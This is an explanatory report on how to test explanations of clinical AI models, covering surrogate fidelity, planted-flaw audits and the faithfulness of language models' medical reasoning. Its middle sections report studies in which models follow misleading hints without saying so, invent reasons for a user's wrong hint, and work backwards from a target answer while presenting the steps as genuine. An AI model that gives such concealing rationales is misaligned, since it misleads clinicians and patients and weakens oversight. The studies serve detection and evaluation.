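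| Distance from the explained case | Share of test cases | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.258 |
| From 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.580 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.795 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.742 |

The overall skill of 0.742 mostly reflects cases far from the one being explained. For that case, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 19 percentage points on average. This was a hard test, because a surrogate with a straight boundary had to approximate a curved one where the network was least certain. But patients close to a cutoff also have good reason to ask why they fell on one side of it. A doctor should at least compare the surrogate's output with the model's for the patient in question, because a surrogate that puts her in a different class cannot explain the class the model gave her.

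The test cases should also be possible. In an experiment with US census data, Burger generated cases by adding random noise to real ones, and about 73% of them broke a basic rule, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. Both amounts are zero for most people, so for them the noise makes each amount negative half the time and at least one negative 75% of the time. Adding noise to medical counts such as previous admissions would cause the same problem. When he drew cases from the 150 most similar real records, none broke the rules. A hospital can do the same with patients it left out of the fitting.

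### Stability over repeated runs

If a method uses random samples, testers should run it repeatedly for the same patient and count how often the main variables change. A method without randomness, such as DLIME, gives the same explanation every time, whether or not it is correct, so testers should vary its settings instead. *ExplainReduce* measures a different kind of instability by applying one patient's surrogate to the most similar patients. A large error means the explanation does not apply even to them.

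Explanations that name different main factors can agree with the model equally well. Burger used LIME's fitting procedure on nearby records to explain a random forest's predictions for 250 people. Drawing a new sample changed the top-ranked variable for 8% of them, and shuffling the sample's columns, which broke the links between variables, changed it for 20.4%. Yet the explanations' average squared disagreement with the forest on nearby real people stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. A doctor who checked only agreement would not have noticed that the main factor reported for one person in five could change with how the software drew its sample.

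### Changing an input

The tester has to change a variable to find out whether the model depends on it. She first writes down how the output should change if the explanation is right, then changes the patient's value and runs the model again. In the kidney example, this test would have revealed that the surrogate wrongly relied on urea instead of creatinine.

Few published studies test surrogates for this kind of error. Dembinsky and colleagues found 34 publications with measures of how well a surrogate's outputs match the model's, but only three with measures of whether the two produce their outputs for the same reasons. Those three compare either the variables with the largest Shapley values in each model or the changes that would reverse each model's decision.

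Changing one value at a time can miss a variable that matters. Suppose a model flags patients if their lactate is above 2.5 or their systolic pressure is below 90, and a patient has a lactate of 3.1 and a pressure of 85. Changing either value to normal leaves her flagged, so a tester might conclude that the model uses neither. Changing both to normal removes the flag, so testing pairs of values is also worthwhile. With 25 variables there are only 300 pairs, which a program can test quickly.

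For medical images, *From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) proposes moving a window across the image and recording how the black box's output changes as particular features come into view. A second model, which can process images and text, scores the same parts by following the written explanation. If its scores do not match the black box's outputs, the explanation is wrong or incomplete.

Software can summarise many such changes in one number, but some of these measures are misleading. Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations and checked whether six measures rated the intact version better. One reliable measure, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of variables with their averages and checks whether groups with larger scores in the explanation change the output more. It rated the intact explanation better 98% of the time, and Selbæk and Hammer's own R² did so 97%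 of the time. Another measure, infidelity, makes small random changes to the inputs and compares the expected response with the actual one. It rated the intact version better than one with shuffled effects only 35% of the time.

Two measures that give higher scores to explanations concentrated on a few variables were also wrong about two-thirds of the time. Short explanations are easier to read, but brevity is not evidence that an explanation is true. The experiment may somewhat favour Selbæk and Hammer's own measure, because they calculate it from the curves they damaged. Even so, a sound measure should not score a scrambled explanation above the intact one.

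### Intervening inside the model

Queries cannot reveal a model's internal steps, because different steps can produce the same outputs. A tree that tests lactate before age and one that tests age before lactate may agree on every possible patient. Neural networks allow even more variation. Many use the activation function tanh, for which tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the signs of a neuron's constant term and all its incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Changing the order of the neurons in a layer also leaves the output unchanged.

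Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, made both kinds of change to two small networks that predicted death after a brain haemorrhage. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to describe the networks from their weights. It found the same relationships as before, at nearly the same strengths. In a larger experiment, Astra could also run calculations. It recovered the relationship that Liu and Yang had built into the data in all 39 runs, including 12 in which it could obtain only the network's predictions. Access to the weights gave no measurable benefit, even for networks with 38,401 weights.

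A description that stays the same when every weight changes describes the model's behaviour. Such a description is often enough for a patient. If two models agree on every possible set of values, they also have the same sufficient reasons, and the same corrections to her record would reverse their decisions. But a claim about how the model reaches its output, such as that it compares her with particular past patients, has to be tested inside the model.

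Biloš and colleagues set four conditions for accepting a simple rule as a faithful surrogate of a tabular foundation model, the kind of network that classifies a patient by using a table of past cases:

1. The rule's probabilities have an average correlation of at least 0.85 with the model's.
2. Its accuracy is within three percentage points of the model's.
3. Its classes agree with the model's on held-out cases with a kappa of at least 0.8.
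4. The rule survives an intervention that preserves only the parts of the model it names.

The nearest-average rule for TabICLv2 met all four on 43 of the 49 data sets, and the weighted vote for TabPFNv2 met them on 40. These counts are more informative than simply calling a rule "faithful". Biloš and colleagues accept the vote for TabPFNv2 despite an average accuracy gap of five points, but say that a similar vote for Mitra, with a gap of 4.5 points, does not fully meet their standard. They still use it as the closest simple description of Mitra.

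The fourth condition is the only one that concerns more than the model's outputs, and it is hard to meet. The equal-weights experiment on TabPFNv2 disabled the vote instead of preserving it, so it showed only that the model depends on the vote. Biloš and colleagues acknowledge that later parts of the network may contribute when there are many classes.

Even a large drop in accuracy can be misleading. Disabling one early block of TabICLv2 reduced its accuracy by 28 percentage points, but a new classifier trained on what remained in the network was still right for 75% of cases, compared with 81% before the block was disabled. Most of the information about the classes had survived, but the rest of the network could no longer use it. A tester who saw only the 28-point drop might have concluded that the block contained the model's information about the diagnosis.

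### Planting a known flaw

In most of these tests, nobody knows the right explanation in advance. A tester can get around this by adding an error to a copy of the model and checking whether the explanation reveals it. Liu and Yang (2026) did this in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using models trained on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries.

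They trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine, boosted trees and a neural network) to predict two outcomes six months after a stroke: death, and death or dependency. Each of the eight models then got three flawed copies, which made 32 models in all:

| Flaw | What the program did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Underestimated group | Lowered the log-odds by 1 | Patients on aspirin with a visible infarct |
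| Reversed risk factor | Subtracted twice the factor's effect | Drowsiness appears to lower the risk |
| Implausible step | Raised or lowered the log-odds by 1 above a cutoff | Risk of death falls above age 78 |

These errors are large, since lowering the log-odds by 1 turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. But a large error in a small group hardly affects an overall fidelity score. The patients on aspirin with a visible infarct made up 6% of the training set. If the model's log-odds had a variance of 2, a surrogate that missed this flaw and reproduced everything else would still have an R² of about 1 − 0.06/2 = 0.97.

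GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could send the model any patient values and get back the log-odds, but could not inspect the model or the patients' records. It was instructed to produce a surrogate and a list of problems, but was not told that anyone had planted flaws. Liu and Yang had set the rules for judging the answers in advance, and a program applied them.

Astra's surrogates reproduced the models' log-odds on later patients with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a standard surrogate the researchers designed. Astra did worst on the neural networks, where its log-odds were off by 0.27 on average, enough to turn a risk of 50% into 43% or 57%. Its surrogates were also too long for a doctor to read to a patient, although a program can test them. They had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the standard surrogate.

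Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three failures were on one model, in which the program had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder, the smallest of the reversed effects. The three runs on each model always agreed, so there are effectively only 24 cases, 23 of them successful. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 80% to 99%.

The lists of problems were much less reliable. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the program could check, 60% failed. The usual requirement was an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. After seeing this result, Liu and Yang sorted the failures by cause:

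| Result of the check | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present in the model, but too small | 412 | 38% |
| True for some patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real in the model. Almost all of those in the second row concerned small steps in tree-based models, whose predictions do change in steps. But a doctor would have had to find the one serious problem among many trivial ones. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the serious problem was first on the list. However, on the models without a planted flaw, 21 of 24 runs also listed at least one problem, and in 11 of them the program could not find the first one in the model. A user does not know whether her model has a serious flaw, so she has to check even the first item.

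An ordinary script that Liu and Yang wrote found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed the check. They had designed it for these three kinds of flaw, given it a list of established risk factors and used nearly the same measures in it as in the check. Astra had no such list, but its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw. The study therefore cannot show how well either would find other kinds. The script is the better choice for a hospital that knows which kind of error it wants to find.

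A faithful description of a model can also include patterns that are not true of patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models, and only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of variables. In their earlier study, Liu and Yang trained some networks on data with no unusual relationship built in. Astra still listed three to eight unexpected relationships per run. These were all small irregularities in the networks, and Astra gave their sizes correctly, but a doctor could have mistaken them for medical findings.

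The stroke audit could not test whether Astra traced the models' internal steps, because the program had added each flaw to the model's output. In the earlier study, which came closer to a real fault, Liu and Yang trained a network on simulated records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65, so the network itself learned to underestimate their risk. With a calculator, Astra identified this group in all six runs, three of which used queries alone. This showed whose risk the network would underestimate, but not which of its neurons produced the error.

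## Reasons a language model gives for a diagnosis

In the stroke audit, a language model described other models, and a program could check its descriptions by running those models. Doctors and patients also ask language models directly for diagnoses, and the answers usually include reasons. For example, a model might suggest a blood clot in the lung and cite the patient's swollen calf and fast pulse.

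The reasons a language model gives for a diagnosis are also output from the black box. The model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing each token from the text before it. This process doesn't guarantee that a sentence about the calf accurately describes how the calf affected the diagnosis.

If the model writes the diagnosis first, the reasons that follow cannot have influenced it, though they may still be correct. Reasoning written before the answer, called a chain of thought, becomes part of the model's input, so it can affect the answer. It has no effect if the model would have given the same answer without it. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls written reasoning decorative if it does not affect the answer. Decorative reasoning is unfaithful only if it also misdescribes what did affect the answer.

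Many recent models write a long reasoning trace and then a separate response for the user. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, point out that the providers of leading commercial models withhold the full trace. A doctor who uses one of these models sees only the response.

### Adding a misleading hint

One way researchers test a language model's stated reasons is to ask it a medical question with and without a sentence that favours a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer much more often when the sentence is present, the sentence is causing the switch, and an explanation that doesn't mention it is missing a decisive factor.

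*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three language models on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of the US medical licensing exam, after adding a hint that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 switched to that option on 72% of the questions, Claude 4.1 Opus on 77% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 82%. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint in 51% of cases, and the other two models' explanations almost never did. Models trained to follow instructions can be expected to follow a hint, but a doctor who reads only the medical reasons would not know that they had.

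Linzmayer and Elhadad compared two kinds of misleading sentence, a bare assertion that a wrong option was correct and a fabricated clinical claim supporting that option. They measured the effect on 8,627 questions and checked 1,153 of them to see whether the models mentioned the sentence.

| | R1-14B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option after a fabricated claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
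| Chose the wrong option after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Response did not mention the fabricated claim | 10% | 54% | 52% |
| Response did not mention the bare assertion | 73% | 93% | 87% |

The assertion had the larger effect on every model, but the responses mentioned it less often. The traces, which a doctor would not see, mentioned the misleading sentence far more often than the responses did. The traces from gpt-oss-120b omitted it only 2% to 6% of the time.

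A response can omit the sentence without being misleading, because the sentence may have had no effect on the answer. Of the responses that left out the fabricated claim, at most 15% had chosen the wrong option, compared with 61% to 88% of those that left out the assertion.

A misleading sentence can influence a reasoning trace that never mentions it. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 traces in which R1-14B, a small open model, had reached the wrong option without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each trace at several points, attached the first part to the original question without the misleading sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any remaining tendency to choose the wrong option had to come from the written reasoning. When the misleading sentence was a fabricated claim, the wrong option typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the trace.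 When it was an assertion, this took almost three-quarters of the trace, though some of that delay may be normal for this model.

This reasoning affected the model's answer, since it led the model to the wrong answer even after the misleading sentence was removed. A doctor could follow every step of such reasoning and still not learn why it went wrong.

### Changing or removing a clinical detail

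Xu and colleagues altered clinical details in questions from four medical benchmarks and tested 14 models, most of them small. When they changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and gave the same answer. For the 11 models whose reasoning they could examine, 72.9% of changes to age, sex, severity or a negation neither appeared in the reasoning nor altered the answer.

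That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two doctors reviewed 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. An accurate explanation can leave out a detail that makes no difference to the answer. The mountain sickness example is more worrying, because the reasoning described a condition that was no longer in the question.

Two further tests by Xu and colleagues are more convincing. In the first, they damaged the written reasoning, for instance by cutting it short or deleting a step, and let the model continue. Accuracy changed by less than two percentage points in 12 of the 14 models. The question stayed visible, so a model could ignore the damaged text and solve the problem again. In the second, nine models answered without writing any reasoning, and the median model did about as well. Most of the models could apparently answer exam questions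 like these without the reasoning they wrote.

Other researchers removed the details that a model had cited. Afolabi and colleagues asked for a quotation from the question with every reasoning step, then blanked out one quotation at a time. About 10% of the removals changed the answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions and found that removing a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. They call concepts "cited-but-unused" when removing them did not change the answer.

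That conclusion does not follow, because a model may use several findings and still give the same answer when any one of them is missing, as with the patient flagged for either high lactate or low blood pressure. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one finding at a time gives only a lower bound.

Bolla and colleagues also found that removals changed 39.8% of wrong answers but only 21.2% of correct ones, and suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. A simpler explanation is that models are less certain about questions they get wrong, so almost any edit can change the answer. Some answers may also have changed by chance, since one model gave its usual answer only 73% of the time when Bolla and colleagues repeated the same question.

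*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) cautions that if deleting a phrase changes the model's answer, this does not prove the stated reason was faithful either. The answer can also change because the deletion made the question harder to understand.

### When the written steps matter

Written reasoning should be more informative when a model cannot reach the answer without it. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, but it can use the results of earlier steps once it has written them down. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) summarises proofs that this lets a model solve problems it could not solve in a single pass. For example, to decide whether a patient is eligible for extra cancer screening, a model may have to find her age and family history, calculate her risk and compare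 it with a guideline. If the answer depends on the written risk figure, changing that figure should change the answer.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found such a difference on 100 questions that were not specifically medical. Without a hint, 58% of a model's responses contained at least one step that affected the answer, compared with 15% when the prompt suggested an answer. The same model may therefore rely on its written steps much more for some questions than for others.

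The length of a model's reasoning does not show whether the steps helped. Basu gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 301 questions about patients' records, which ranged from looking up a single fact to combining four or more sources. The model wrote more reasoning when a question required more steps, although the correlation was only 0.31. Without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from 30.6% on the simplest questions to 17.6% on the most complex. Extended reasoning did not significantly reduce that decline.

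A doctor can check a written calculation whether or not the model used it, and may find an error she would have missed from the answer alone. But she cannot learn from it whether something missing from the text had more influence. Access to the trace helps only partly. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's study, a second language model that read an open model's trace, with guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the answers that the misleading sentences had corrupted, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. When it read responses instead, it caught at most 32% for any model.

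### Tracing a diagnosis inside Claude

Another approach is to ignore the stated reasons and examine the computation. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, using a model called Claude 3.5 Haiku. Single neurons are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. The researchers therefore worked in four steps:

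1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept.
2. Label a feature by reading the passages of text that activate it.
3. For one prompt, calculate how the active features affect each other and the next token. Remove the weak connections and group related features by hand. The result is called an attribution graph.
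4. Suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In the main medical example, a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, a blood pressure of 162/98 and mildly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to name one other symptom to ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication involving high blood pressure.

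Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word was not in the prompt and Claude had not yet written it. Pregnancy features contributed most to their activation, followed by blood pressure features. Features for gallbladder and bile duct diseases were also active. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those diseases. This is good evidence that the preeclampsia features helped determine the original answer.

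Claude's written rationale, given after its answer, also named preeclampsia, so it was right about the main point. In another case, a man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and Claude suggested asking about chest pain, explaining that it could indicate a heart attack or another urgent condition. The features for such conditions were active, but the man's symptoms contributed only weakly to them, and the researchers could not tell whether urgency had influenced the answer.

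They also traced a case outside medicine in which Claude worked backwards from a target answer to choose an intermediate value that would produce it. Anyone reading its reasoning steps in order would have taken that value for a genuine result.

The method leaves out much of the computation. The features do not reproduce the neurons' outputs exactly, and the researchers add the difference as "error nodes" that nobody can interpret. They also copy the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without explaining them. They remove weak connections too, which leaves out more of the computation. An attribution graph is therefore a surrogate built from the model's internals, and it needs support from the interventions in step 4. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that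 even those graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The preeclampsia case was also a textbook one with an obvious leading diagnosis.

### Later work on medical models

Researchers have since applied related methods to open models. In *Efficient Transcoder Adaptation for Fine-Tuned Models*, Tan, Xue and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs for a small Gemma model and a version with extra medical training. In both, they found pattern matching and multi-step reasoning running in parallel, so a single chain of written steps would leave out part of the process. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated the labelling and grouping of features, which earlier researchers had done by hand.

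Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, used 8,617 hospital discharge summaries to look for features that matched 17 broad disease groups, such as circulatory or respiratory disease. They found such features in all 11 models. In the Qwen models, the best single feature separated a group from the others with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92. The features responded mainly to the full description of a case. Of the ten best for each group, only two or three became active when the text was just the name of a diagnosis. Strengthening the relevant features produced 1.1 to 2.3 more correct diagnoses per hundred cases in the Qwen models, so the features had some influence on the output. But a feature for circulatory disease is too general to explain why a model diagnosed a heart attack rather than heart failure.

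The internal cause of a misleading explanation may also be hard to find. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) studied how MedGemma-27B, a medical model, produces false reasons to support a user's wrong hint. They found that the bias was spread widely through the network, so monitoring one feature is unlikely to be enough.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, compared the influence of models' internal features on their answers with the reasons the models gave. They gave two Gemma-2 models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The models had to state the patient's race, answer yes or no and then explain. When the researchers strengthened a feature associated with Black patients, the share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger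 one. Strengthening a feature associated with white patients changed the share by −1 point in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one.

After the researchers strengthened the feature for Black patients, none of the explanations mentioned race. In one example, the smaller model instead cited stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition. The feature also responded to mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and imprisonment, so strengthening it may have made the model treat the patient as someone with a violent history as well as a Black patient. Either way, the explanations left out what the researchers had changed, and a doctor reading them would have had no reason to suspect the change.

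## Choosing an explanation and reporting it to clinicians and patients

The right explanation depends on what the person wants to know, whether the hospital can run the model, what type of model it is and how much harm a wrong explanation could do. A hospital can work through these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. **What does the person want to know?** If a patient suspects a wrong entry in her record, correct the entry and run the model again. If she wants to know why a treatment suits her, use a complementary rule and present it as a description of a group of patients. Go on only if she is asking about the model's decision.
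2. **Can the hospital run the model on altered values?** If not, the hospital cannot test an explanation of her result, so the doctor should not give one.
3. **Does the model have a short exact trace?** A small tree, a linear formula and k-means all do. For a forest of moderate size, a solver can usually find a sufficient reason. If the result is short enough to read to the patient, use it.
4. **Has a surrogate passed its tests?** Neural networks and large forests often leave no other option. The surrogate should have met a threshold, set in advance, on held-out patients like this one. It should also give her the same class as the model and rely on variables that change the model's output.
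5. **Did nothing pass?** Then report the model's output and its accuracy for similar patients, and give no individual reason.

Language models belong at the last step, because the reasons they write may not be what produced the diagnosis.

The possible harm determines how strict the thresholds should be and whether to use a black box at all. A rough explanation is enough for a prompt to repeat a blood test. For a decision to withhold chemotherapy, the hospital should use a readable model if one is about as accurate.

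The choice is harder if the black box is clearly better. Suppose it finds 425 of a hospital's 500 sepsis cases a year, and the best readable model finds 400 with the same number of alarms. Switching to the readable model would mean more missed cases unless doctors who can read its reasons catch at least 25 of the cases it misses. A hospital could test this in a trial but should not assume it.

### What to write down

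Suppose a neural network flags a 64-year-old woman as likely to deteriorate within a day. She has a lactate of 3.4 and takes 26 breaths a minute. The hospital also has a surrogate tree, which puts her in the high-risk class by the rule "lactate above 2.5 and more than 24 breaths a minute". The report to her doctor could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Deterioration network, version 3.2. Risk 38%, above the cutoff of 30% |
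| Source of the rule | Decision tree fitted to the network's outputs for 6,000 earlier patients |
| Agreement overall | 1,880 of 2,000 held-out patients (94%) |
| Agreement for patients like her | 123 of the 150 most similar held-out patients (82%) |
| Agreement on this patient | Yes, both say high risk |
| Lactate changed to 1.2 | Risk 17%, no flag |
| Breathing rate changed to 16 | Risk 36%, still flagged |
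| Role of the model | Advice only. The doctor decides on treatment |

The figure for similar patients matters more to her than the overall one, but it is less certain because it comes from only 150 patients. The true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 87%. The last two tests support only half of the tree's rule. Her lactate determined whether she was flagged, while her breathing rate hardly mattered on its own.

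Her doctor could accurately tell her, "The program put you in its high-risk group, and it would not have done so if your lactate had been normal and everything else the same."

The doctor would mislead the patient by saying, "The program put you in its high-risk group because your lactate is high and you are breathing fast." This sounds more natural, but it presents the tree's rule as the network's reason and is probably wrong about her breathing. The doctor may also need to explain that neither sentence means that lowering her lactate would prevent her from deteriorating.

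To justify closer monitoring, the doctor can instead cite what happened to earlier patients. She might say that 4 in 10 of those with a high lactate and fast breathing got worse within a day. If the records support that figure, the statement is true regardless of what the network computed.

### When the rule and the model disagree

If a surrogate puts the patient in a different class than the model does, the hospital should not give the doctor the surrogate's rule as a reason for the model's decision. It also should not search for another rule that happens to agree with the model, because with enough candidates, one nearly always will. It is better to change the patient's input values and run the model again, or to give no individual reason.

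The hospital should also count these cases. The tree above disagreed with the network on 120 of the 2,000 held-out patients. If many of those 120 came from one ward, the tree needs refitting or should not be used there. Software that hides the disagreements would leave doctors thinking the tree always matches the network.

A disagreement with a complementary rule is different because, with two classes, either the rule or the model must be wrong about the patient. The doctor should first check the record for errors, then look at what happened to earlier patients with the same disagreement. If the model flagged 60 patients that the rule did not and 9 of them deteriorated, the observed risk was 15%. Knowing this risk is more useful than choosing whichever of the two is more accurate overall. The report should show both results and the doctor's reason for her decision.

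### Whether explanations help doctors reject wrong advice

Explanations could make a model safer if they helped doctors notice its mistakes. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the AI predictions came from a model that was deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

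Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the predictions added or took away.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial therefore showed no clear protection, though a useful benefit remains possible. This is consistent with the earlier finding that highlighted regions helped radiologists identify lung lesions, because an explanation can raise average accuracy without helping much when the model is wrong.

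Highlighted regions are also a weak test of explanations in general, because they show which part of an image influenced the model but not how it affected the classification. A rule such as "age 80 or over" would have made the bias explicit, and more clinicians might have rejected it. Rules would need to be tested in the same way before we could assume that they work.

Such a test should measure separately how often doctors reject the model's wrong outputs and how often they accept its correct ones. Suppose a model is wrong for 100 of 1,000 patients. An explanation raises the share of wrong outputs that doctors reject from 40% to 60%, but lowers the share of correct outputs they accept from 95% to 90%. Doctors would then reject 20 more wrong outputs, but also 45 more correct ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

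### Explaining radiotherapy risk to patients

Rules may also fail simply because people find them hard to use. In *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, Umbrico, Bologna and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts arm lymphoedema (lasting swelling) after radiotherapy for breast cancer. The developers had trained 30 neural networks on the records of 4,177 women and extracted 207 rules from them, averaging 3.5 conditions each. Several rules can match the same woman, and together they may repeat a variable many times.

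Umbrico and colleagues therefore grouped the model's 79 inputs into 29 factors, such as smoking or type of surgery, and scored each factor using the rules that matched the patient. Suppose a woman matches two rules, which cover 300 and 100 patients. Body mass index (BMI) is one of three conditions in the first rule and one of two in the second. The first rule has 75% of the total coverage, so BMI's score from that rule is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25. The second has the other 25%, so BMI's score from it is 0.25 × 1/2 = 0.125. The method keeps the larger score and multiplies it by the percentage of matching rules that mention BMI. Both rules mention it, so the result is 0.25 × 100 = 25, which is then rescaled.

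In a user study, 29 people, some of them AI experts, rated three formats for four patient profiles on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Format | Easy to interpret | Useful |
|---|---|---|
| Matching rules | 2.06 | 2.46 |
| Radar chart of factors | 3.45 | 3.33 |
| List of factors | 3.85 | 3.82 |

People clearly preferred a short list to the rules, and the AI experts did not differ significantly from the others. But the study measured opinions, not whether anyone understood the risk correctly, made a better decision or noticed a wrong prediction.

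The list could mislead patients too. It shows each factor's "impact" on the risk as a percentage, but the percentage for BMI doesn't measure how a patient's risk would change with her BMI. Umbrico and colleagues themselves warn that changing a high-scoring factor may not change the predicted class. A woman who sees BMI at the top of the list might reasonably conclude that losing weight would lower her result. A less striking but accurate wording would be "BMI appears often in the rules that match you."

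The scoring method also lost some fidelity. The researchers replaced up to ten of each woman's top-ranked inputs, one after another, with values from other patients and recorded how far the score for her predicted class fell. The average fall was 0.259 with their ranking, 0.299 when they counted how often each input appeared in the matching rules, 0.378 with Shapley values, and 0.039 with random rankings. These tests used a predictor rebuilt from the rules, so they do not measure how well the rules match the original networks.

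LIME did slightly worse, at 0.225, and its explanations were nearly the same for everyone. Four inputs were among its top five for more than 99% of the women. Two of the four recorded only that information was missing, one about diabetes and one about the type of radiotherapy. Grouping could hide this from a doctor, since a missing entry about radiotherapy might appear on screen only as "radiotherapy technique".

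Even a faithful list of reasons should be reported with the model's accuracy. The rebuilt predictor classified 1,044 of the 3,670 women in the analysis as high-risk, but only 259 of all 4,177 women developed lymphoedema. At least three-quarters of the women classified as high-risk therefore never developed it. A woman who saw only the reasons for her high-risk result could easily think the swelling was likely.

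### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. If the law permits such a decision, they can ask a human to intervene and can contest it. Scholars long disagreed about whether the regulation also gives a right to an explanation, because only a non-binding recital mentions one (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026).

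The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22, on how automated decisions must be explained to the people they affect. An Austrian phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that people can understand which of their data were used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough. Telling someone how far different data would have changed the result may be appropriate. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the person affected may see.

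A complementary rule would not meet this standard, because it describes patients and not the procedure that the model applied. It is unclear whether a surrogate would meet it. The words "actually applied" count against a surrogate that uses urea when the model uses creatinine. A court might accept a surrogate if someone has tested its variables and its local agreement with the model, but the press release does not address this. The safest statement comes from running the model itself, as the sentence about the woman's lactate does, though it may need a description of the other data used.

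It is also uncertain how often the ruling applies in hospitals, where a doctor usually makes the final decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital whose staff almost always follow a model's output. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

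Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* reproduces the article's wording.

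The right to an explanation covers only the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, and most diagnostic software falls under the medical device rules in Annex I instead. Emergency triage systems are listed in Annex III but may also be medical devices, according to draft guidelines described in RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*. A patient may therefore have a right to an explanation of her place in the emergency queue but not of how software read her scan.

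It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main high-risk rules in Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. But it did postpone the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, so a hospital could argue that no system counts as high-risk until December 2027.

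If a system was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers it only after its design changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which could include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

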